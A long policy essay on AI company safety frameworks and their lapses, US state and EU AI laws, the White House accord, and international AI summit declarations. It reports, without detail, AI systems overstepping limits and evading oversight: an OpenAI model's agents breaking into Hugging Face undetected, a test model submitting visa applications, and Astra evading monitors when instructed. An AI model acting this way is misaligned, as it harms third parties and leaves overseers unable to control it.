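Anthropic disclosed its first lapses in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the testing interval from three months to six, to prevent rushed testing.

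Other lapses concern safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first report on its safety about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. After 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, the company said that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying that the model was not a frontier model. In both cases, the company itself decided whether its model was the kind that needed a prompt report. OpenAI did better with Astra, publishing a safety overview on the day of release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) even discloses that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to.

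OpenAI's most specific promise of resources was one of the least successful. In July 2023 it announced that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and said the team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI disbanded the team.

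The promise specified an amount and an end date but no yearly schedule, and nobody outside the company could check the allocation. OpenAI could technically still claim to be on time, because the four years run until July 2027. It could also count safety work by other teams toward the total. If OpenAI had promised to publish the team's share every quarter, outsiders would have seen the shortfall within months.

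### Staff as enforcers

Leike described a shortage of computing power that nobody outside OpenAI could have measured. Anthropic's policy lets employees report suspected violations anonymously, protects them from retaliation, and bans agreements that stop former staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI also has an internal channel for reporting violations. If these channels fail, employees can resign or speak publicly.

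In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports a surge of public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

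On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, which carried both sides' accounts, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

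Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but the effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who can't tell which contact with outside testers is legitimate may avoid it altogether, which would make outside testing less useful.

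*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports that view, because the model responsible was one OpenAI had not released.

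Employees can draw attention to a problem, but they may not be able to delay a model, because those who resign lose their access and those who stay depend on the company. Their position is also weaker when a safety framework is vague. After the changes of February 2026, an Anthropic employee who thinks a model's safeguards are inadequate can no longer point to a general rule that the company must stop.

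### Would a fixed text bind companies to outdated science?

The companies' best argument for revising their frameworks is that they wrote the first ones before anyone knew how to test for these dangers. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its original policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, but its tests could not measure it reliably. The requirement to test every three months also made the tests worse, because staff put frequency ahead of quality. The company has redefined its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that had followed its 2023 rules exactly might have spent much of its effort on the wrong tests.

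OpenAI removed its threshold for persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added one for manipulation five months later. If better science were the main reason for such revisions, companies with access to similar evidence should move in roughly the same direction. One of the two may have read the evidence better, but both evidently had a good deal of choice in how to respond to it.

The argument also fails to justify the largest change, dropping the promise to pause, because that promise did not depend on any particular test. Anthropic could have updated its tests every month and still promised to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Its stated reason for dropping the promise was what rivals might do. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI similarly argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, so all companies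 should have to meet the same safety thresholds. Astra suggests that a leading company can survive a unilateral delay of a few weeks, but nobody has tried one of six months.

Companies could avoid the problem of time inconsistency, in which they drop a rule just as it becomes burdensome, and still keep most of the flexibility they need. Anthropic only has to publish a change by the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no chance to object beforehand. It could instead let stricter rules take effect immediately and make looser ones wait 90 days, unless an outside body agreed to an exception. The wait would slightly delay corrections to a bad test. But Anthropic could not then have excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard eight days before it applied. It would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against them, delay the model, or persuade somebody outside the company that the old rule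 was wrong.

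## What the White House accord and the AI laws do about a broken commitment

No outside body can stop Anthropic or OpenAI from rewriting its safety framework. But since January 2026, California has been able to penalise the largest AI developers for failing to follow the frameworks they publish, and since August, the European Union has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models. The White House accord of September 2026 instead relies on companies to police themselves.

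### Four layers and no penalty

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed it with President Trump. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

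1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models out of computer systems they are not meant to enter.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
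4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. If a company never hires an auditor, its directors can object and the administration can express displeasure. That displeasure may matter, because the federal government buys AI services and decides which chips Nvidia may export. But whether the president uses this leverage depends on his other priorities, and a company he favours for other reasons might have little to fear.

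### The December and January deadlines

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House announced five, which Stan sets out:

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
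| January 2027 | Adopt a minimum set of internal standards for the controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. An outsider can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor and who it is. The board meeting is a weaker promise because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

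The deadlines, however, allow auditors to start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist. The board committees may then review compliance when the standards are only days old and the auditors have no findings yet. The audits have no set end date, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no report for two years, and still meet every deadline.

The auditor clause also meets few of the conditions for a credible audit. The auditor should be independent, but the company hires the auditor and can look for a lenient firm. In the Gujarat trial, ending companies' choice of auditor was one of four changes that together made auditors more honest. None of the accord's four layers requires a second team to repeat some of the tests, or protects an auditor who reports bad news from losing the contract. The report goes to a committee of the company's own board.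 Directors can delay a model, which gives them more power than most readers of an audit, but they answer to shareholders who want it released.

### The arguments over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

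Speed is a good argument for this approach. The companies signed about two months after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, while California's AI safety law took about a year to go from first draft to taking effect. The accord also covers some things the Californian law leaves out, notably an external audit and a role for the board. If the companies learn which controls work, Congress could later make them law, a possibility the accord mentions.

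Critics doubt that moral pressure will be enough. *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarises a Newsweek commentary arguing that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

A more serious worry is that the accord will reduce support for legislation, as modest voluntary programmes did in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. The threat of regulation, which gives companies a reason to keep such promises, already looks weak. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

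The task force has shown that it will criticise companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that it took its first action after one of Anthropic's test models submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned all AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They are also building a system for companies to report hacks and other failures, and have until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. If they recommend penalties, the accord may prove to be the first step Amodei hoped for.

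### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly regulate how companies describe and manage catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act is much broader, but its rules for general-purpose models address similar issues.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
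| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
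| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Under the code of practice, if it has signed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, alongside a new oversight office | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

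SB 53 legally requires companies to follow the rules they write for themselves. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law also prohibits materially false statements about whether a company is following its rules.

This closes one gap but gives companies a reason to promise less. An ambitious promise in a voluntary framework brought good publicity and carried no legal risk, but breaking the same promise under SB 53 can lead to a fine, so a cautious lawyer would replace "we will" with "we may". A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026.

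Companies can also leave their strongest promises out of the legal documents they publish. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. OpenAI published its own legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. Publishing separate documents makes it less clear which of a company's promises the state can enforce.

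The fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier worked example, a delay would have cost the company $30 million, and monitoring and reputation made accepting the delay worth only $19 million to it. A $1 million fine with a 75 percent chance of detection raises that to $19.75 million, so the company would still break its promise. At the same chance of detection, a fine of about $15 million would have been enough to make it keep the promise.

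In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended law relies on disclosure, as California's does, and has much lower penalties, but it also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

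The EU's potential fines are far larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to restrict the model or take it off the European market. That last power resembles cancelling the permits to protect Los Cedros, because both stop a company from doing something it needs permission to do. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

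The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the AI Act but must show compliance another way. Under the code, signatories write a safety framework, carry it out, and send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. If a signatory ignored its framework, the Commission could treat this as evidence that it had not reduced its risks as the Act requires. The code doesn't generally require companies to publish the whole framework, so outsiders may not know what a company has promised the AI Office.

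### OpenAI and the first tests of California's law

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, over GPT-5.3-Codex. It made further allegations in September, described by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had committed itself to rating each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk:

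- hacking
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and Astra in September. It did not publish any of these ratings for the three releases.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had just drawn attention to. OpenAI may have assigned the ratings privately, and a court might have to decide whether that is enough to comply.

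The largest possible fine would be $3 million if the state counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing rating. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors that month, 2,500 times the larger fine.

Another gap is that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and an attack on another company's servers doesn't easily fit those categories. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

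California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to pursue OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation in August and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

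The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI was not obliged to give that assurance, but the state is now using it as grounds for a lawsuit.

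The court may reject these allegations. But the remedies could matter more than a fine under SB 53, because the state is seeking an injunction as well as civil penalties. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and OpenAI could not revise that order by itself.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws since 2025. In July of that year the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision from a budget bill that would have banned enforcement of many of them. In December Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal funding from states and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect the next month.

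The White House (2026) proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which would have Congress replace burdensome state laws with a national standard. It was still a proposal in July 2026. If Congress passed something like it without requiring companies to follow their own frameworks, companies could lose their existing legal duty to do so before most courts had considered what that duty means.

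The Soy Moratorium, a private promise, collapsed after state governments turned against it. With AI, the federal government could weaken the state laws that make such promises enforceable. But the White House proposal would still let states apply their general fraud and consumer protection laws, so suits like California's might survive even if SB 53 did not.

### When a voluntary statement becomes enforceable

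A company has no general duty to publish a safety promise, but it may break the law if the promise misleads people. Under US federal law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on such statements. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so the accord's signatories deal regularly with an official who could act against them.

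Deception law is much more effective against false statements of fact than against broken promises. "An outside auditor checks our controls" is false if there is no auditor, while "We plan to hire an auditor" is deceptive only if the company had no such plan. As companies begin to announce that they have met the accord's deadlines, they will make more statements of fact, which are easier to prove wrong.

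The federal route is usually slow. The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement, but it can get an order against the company and seek a fine if the company breaks it. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order over claims that it had deceived users by telling them they could keep their information private. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

California can seek penalties immediately. Its unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misleading communication separately. In a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the state won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation. This vague old law can therefore lead to much larger penalties than SB 53, which legislators wrote for AI companies.

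Securities law protects investors from false statements that matter to the value of their shares. The mining company Vale had assured investors that its dams were safe, but in 2019 one of them collapsed in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of obtaining fraudulent safety certificates, and the company paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. An AI company would risk a similar case if it told investors it had passed an audit that it knew was a sham.

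This risk grows when a company sells shares to the public, because it can be liable for a materially false statement in its offering documents even if it didn't know the statement was false. But companies can protect themselves by disclosing the danger. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu notes. An investor who has read that will find it hard to claim they were misled about the risk in general. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as "we take safety seriously". And a successful case compensates shareholders, who may not be the people an unsafe model has harmed.

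OpenAI is also subject to conditions that don't apply to its rivals. It began as a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have tried to block its 2025 restructuring. They agreed not to after OpenAI accepted terms on how it would be run. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

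These conditions are harder to escape than a safety framework because OpenAI cannot quietly abolish the committee, which has the power to halt a release. But the conditions don't ensure that the committee will use that power. Its members come from the foundation's own board, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that they should have stopped a particular model.

### Did the voluntary frameworks succeed by becoming law?

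Supporters of voluntary frameworks can point out that by the end of 2025, legislators in California, New York and the EU had all made such frameworks part of their rules. Companies had already shown that they could write them, which made it harder to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. Government rules likewise came to cover most of the practices in Responsible Care.

SB 53 succeeds in covering companies that ignored the voluntary commitments. It also prevents large developers from dropping their frameworks without explanation, as many companies did with their climate targets. By January 2027 the law will have been in force for a year, long enough to test the prediction that companies which neglected their pledges would begin to comply.

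But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires companies to stop if they cannot make a model safe, though that promise was the main appeal of the early frameworks. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's proposed ban on unsafe releases was dropped during negotiations with Hochul.

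It is hard to know whether the voluntary frameworks made these weaker laws possible or helped prevent stronger ones. The governors had other reasons to resist stronger laws, including fear of driving AI companies away. But once the companies had frameworks, requiring them to publish and follow those frameworks was an obvious compromise. Legislators could act without deciding which risks were acceptable, and the leading companies had little more to do because they already had most of the documents.

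The EU's rules come closest to having the six features that helped other commitments last, mainly because the Commission can inspect a model and remove it from the market. The accord does best on outside auditing, which the two state laws don't require, but it has no legal means of enforcing the audits.

| Feature | White House accord | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | Deception law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
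| Specific duty for a named party | Partly: dates for hiring auditors, none for finishing audits | Yes for publishing and reporting; companies write their own safety rules | Yes for testing and reporting; less clear on acceptable risk | No new duty; the company must not mislead |
| Independent checking | An outside auditor, hired by the company | No outside audit; New York's new office will assess developers | The AI Office can test models; the code generally expects outside evaluators | Investigators and courts, after a complaint or incident |
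| Costly breach | No legal penalty | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million; possible removal from the market | Potentially large penalties and court orders |
| Organised group with standing | None | None for the public; in California, some employees can sue over retaliation | Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office | Investors, and some consumers who have lost money |
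| Enforcer with money and powers | A task force with no power to fine companies under the accord | State attorneys general | The AI Office, with full powers since August 2026 | The FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state attorneys general |
| Company can't rewrite the text alone | No: companies set their own internal standards | Only partly: companies can't change the law but can change their frameworks | Mostly: companies can revise their frameworks but must tell the AI Office | Yes for past statements; a company can promise less in future |

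## What governments' declarations on AI have led to

Governments have also made promises to one another about AI, mostly in declarations that nobody can enforce. The best-known declarations come from four summits between 2023 and 2026.

### How the wording changed

| Summit | Who signed | Most specific promise | Times "safety" appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Meet again in 2024 | 12 |
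| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Ministers aim to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit | 8 (leaders' text) |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the US or UK | Launch a platform for AI in the public interest | 4 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91, including the US, UK and China | None with a date or a measurable result | 0 |

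Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or by accident. They also resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of these models.

At Seoul, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", which made safety less prominent. But the next day their ministers went into more detail than the Bletchley signatories had. In the statement reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, they named two kinds of severe risk: models that help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds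 at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the Paris signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech, while the British government objected that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

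Both governments returned for the New Delhi declaration. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the summit as the first of the series in the Global South, and much of the declaration is about giving poorer countries access to AI. The text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), refers to "security" instead of safety and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Its signatories mostly "take note" of platforms and guidelines that are themselves voluntary. Companies made two separate commitments at the summit, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The first, on data about how people use AI, may help researchers but does not require anyone to make a model safer.

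Word counts are a crude measure, partly because the texts differ in length, but the governments' promises also weakened. China did not sign the most demanding text, the Seoul ministers' statement. The eleven governments that signed the Seoul leaders' declaration were the same ones that had backed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a side statement at Bletchley. After Bletchley, China, the United States and the United Kingdom did not all sign the same text again until New Delhi, and that text was the vaguest of the four.

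This fits the evidence from treaties that small groups of countries negotiate more effective agreements. But four summits are too few to test the idea. Donald Trump also returned to the White House between Seoul and Paris, and his administration would probably have resisted the Seoul wording however few countries took part.

### What survived the summits

| Product | Staff and money | Date | Result |
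| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | A chair, expert writers and a secretariat, with British government support | Before the next summit | Interim version in May 2024; full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| British AI Safety Institute | Its own technical staff and public budget | None | Became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Staff within a federal standards agency | None | Became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
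| International network of institutes | Staff of the member institutes | None in the Seoul text | First met in November 2024; dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 |
| Proposals for risk thresholds | No body named to write them | Before the Paris summit in February 2025 | Absent from the Paris text |

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest success. Governments agreed at Bletchley to commission a review of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Seoul, ministers asked for the full version in time for the Paris summit, and it appeared about two weeks before the summit. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it does not oblige them to act on it.

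The thresholds also had a due date, but the ministers made no one responsible for producing them. They planned to "collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia", so each participant could wait for the others. Companies meanwhile wrote thresholds into their own safety frameworks, and California's law later required the largest developers to follow those frameworks, without any government having to decide how much risk was too much.

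What lasted generally had paid staff, whether or not it had a set date. Staff may not be the reason, because governments tend to fund what they already intend to keep. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million, about six months before the Bletchley summit. That taskforce became the institute, so the institute's budget was not a result of the declaration. The summit may still have encouraged other countries to set up similar institutes. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that governments agreed in Seoul to launch a network of institutes. Ten members joined the first meeting six months later.

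The two best-known institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of the Paris summit. Britain renamed its institute three days after the summit and said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department presented the renaming of the US institute as a turn away from regulation. But both institutes kept testing models for dangerous abilities, so the official language changed more than the work did, which is the reverse of the usual decoupling.

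### The G7's code of conduct

Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima process, named after the group's 2023 summit in Japan. Its recommendations include testing models for risks before release, publishing their limits and investing in security.

In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Organisations fill in a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes their answers without auditing them. Twenty had taken part by September 2025. The scheme makes answers easier to compare, but it relies on self-assessment, as Responsible Care did before 2005. A developer with poor practices can also choose not to report.

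Researchers at the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group grade how fully governments keep their summit promises, and a related group does the same for the G20. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The researchers average the scores and convert the average to a percentage. If five of eight members comply fully, two partly and one not at all, the average is 0.5, which becomes 75 percent. If all eight comply only partly, the result is 50 percent.

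These scores measure compliance but don't estimate what governments would have done without the summit. A promise to "support" AI research is easy to keep, since most rich countries fund some anyway. A high score on AI promises could therefore be as uninformative as the whaling nations' near-perfect compliance.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have the most capable AI industries, so a promise between them could matter more than a declaration with 91 signatories. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips, one of the main disputes between the two countries.

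China and the United States agreed to the channel at a summit in Washington that week. China's list of the summit's results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also includes an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), called the Chinese statement "light on details". In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

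Bessent hoped for more from the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

#### Two accounts of the Shenzhen talks

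Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. A longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention them either. It says Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy.

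Even Bessent's description leaves the agreement's scope unclear. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved. If a commander approved an attack and an AI system then chose each target, the attack would satisfy this narrower version because a human launched it, but it would break a rule that humans must take part in any military decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

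In an earlier, narrower agreement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the wording, so outsiders at least know what the leaders endorsed, even though they can't inspect either country's command system.

The incident channel has better prospects than the military promise. Both governments lose if one mistakes a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, so each has a reason to send warnings and to believe them. This resembles the assurance game, in which good information may be enough for both sides to cooperate. A country might gain a military advantage by letting machines act faster than people can, and its rival could not easily tell whether a human had approved a strike. Better communication alone would not remove that temptation.

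Mistrust could still keep the channel from working. A government that reports an incident reveals a weakness, and perhaps how much it knows about its own companies' models, so the first serious test will be an incident that one side would prefer to hide. However, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China has stolen AI technology.

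### The case for declarations, and the case against

Declarations can give governments a shared vocabulary, but it is easily lost. The Bletchley signatories agreed on what "frontier" AI meant and recognised both misuse and loss of control as dangers, which gave later negotiators a starting point. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's list of results used "AI".

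The habit of meeting may be worth more than the declarations themselves. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this argument about the United States and China, whose September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Officials who already know whom to call can respond faster in an emergency. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the two governments held their first AI dialogue that month while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Talks between officials can therefore continue when their leaders don't want to promise anything, although a president can end them.

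Summits also create deadlines for scientists and companies. The scientists had to finish their report before the Paris summit, and most of the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by then did so, at least in draft. Laws in California, New York and the EU later drew on such frameworks. This is probably the summits' largest practical effect, though it came from the companies' pledge rather than the governments' own declaration.

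However, a declaration also lets a government appear to have acted. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced support for regulation. An international declaration might have a similar effect on voters, though nobody seems to have tested this. A weak text can also be worse than none if it becomes the new standard. A government that opposes regulation can now cite 91 endorsements of a declaration that recognises industry-led voluntary measures. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

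It is difficult to test the prediction that signing a vague declaration makes a government no more likely to pass binding laws or fund testing. So many countries endorsed the New Delhi text that few similar countries remain for comparison. The Paris declaration provides a little more evidence. The two best-known governments that refused to sign it both kept their testing institutes, so signing was evidently not necessary for keeping one. Some signatories have passed binding laws, but often from plans that began before they signed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit. South Korea passed a broad AI law seven months after hosting the Seoul summit, which could count against the prediction, but its legislators had been debating such bills for years.
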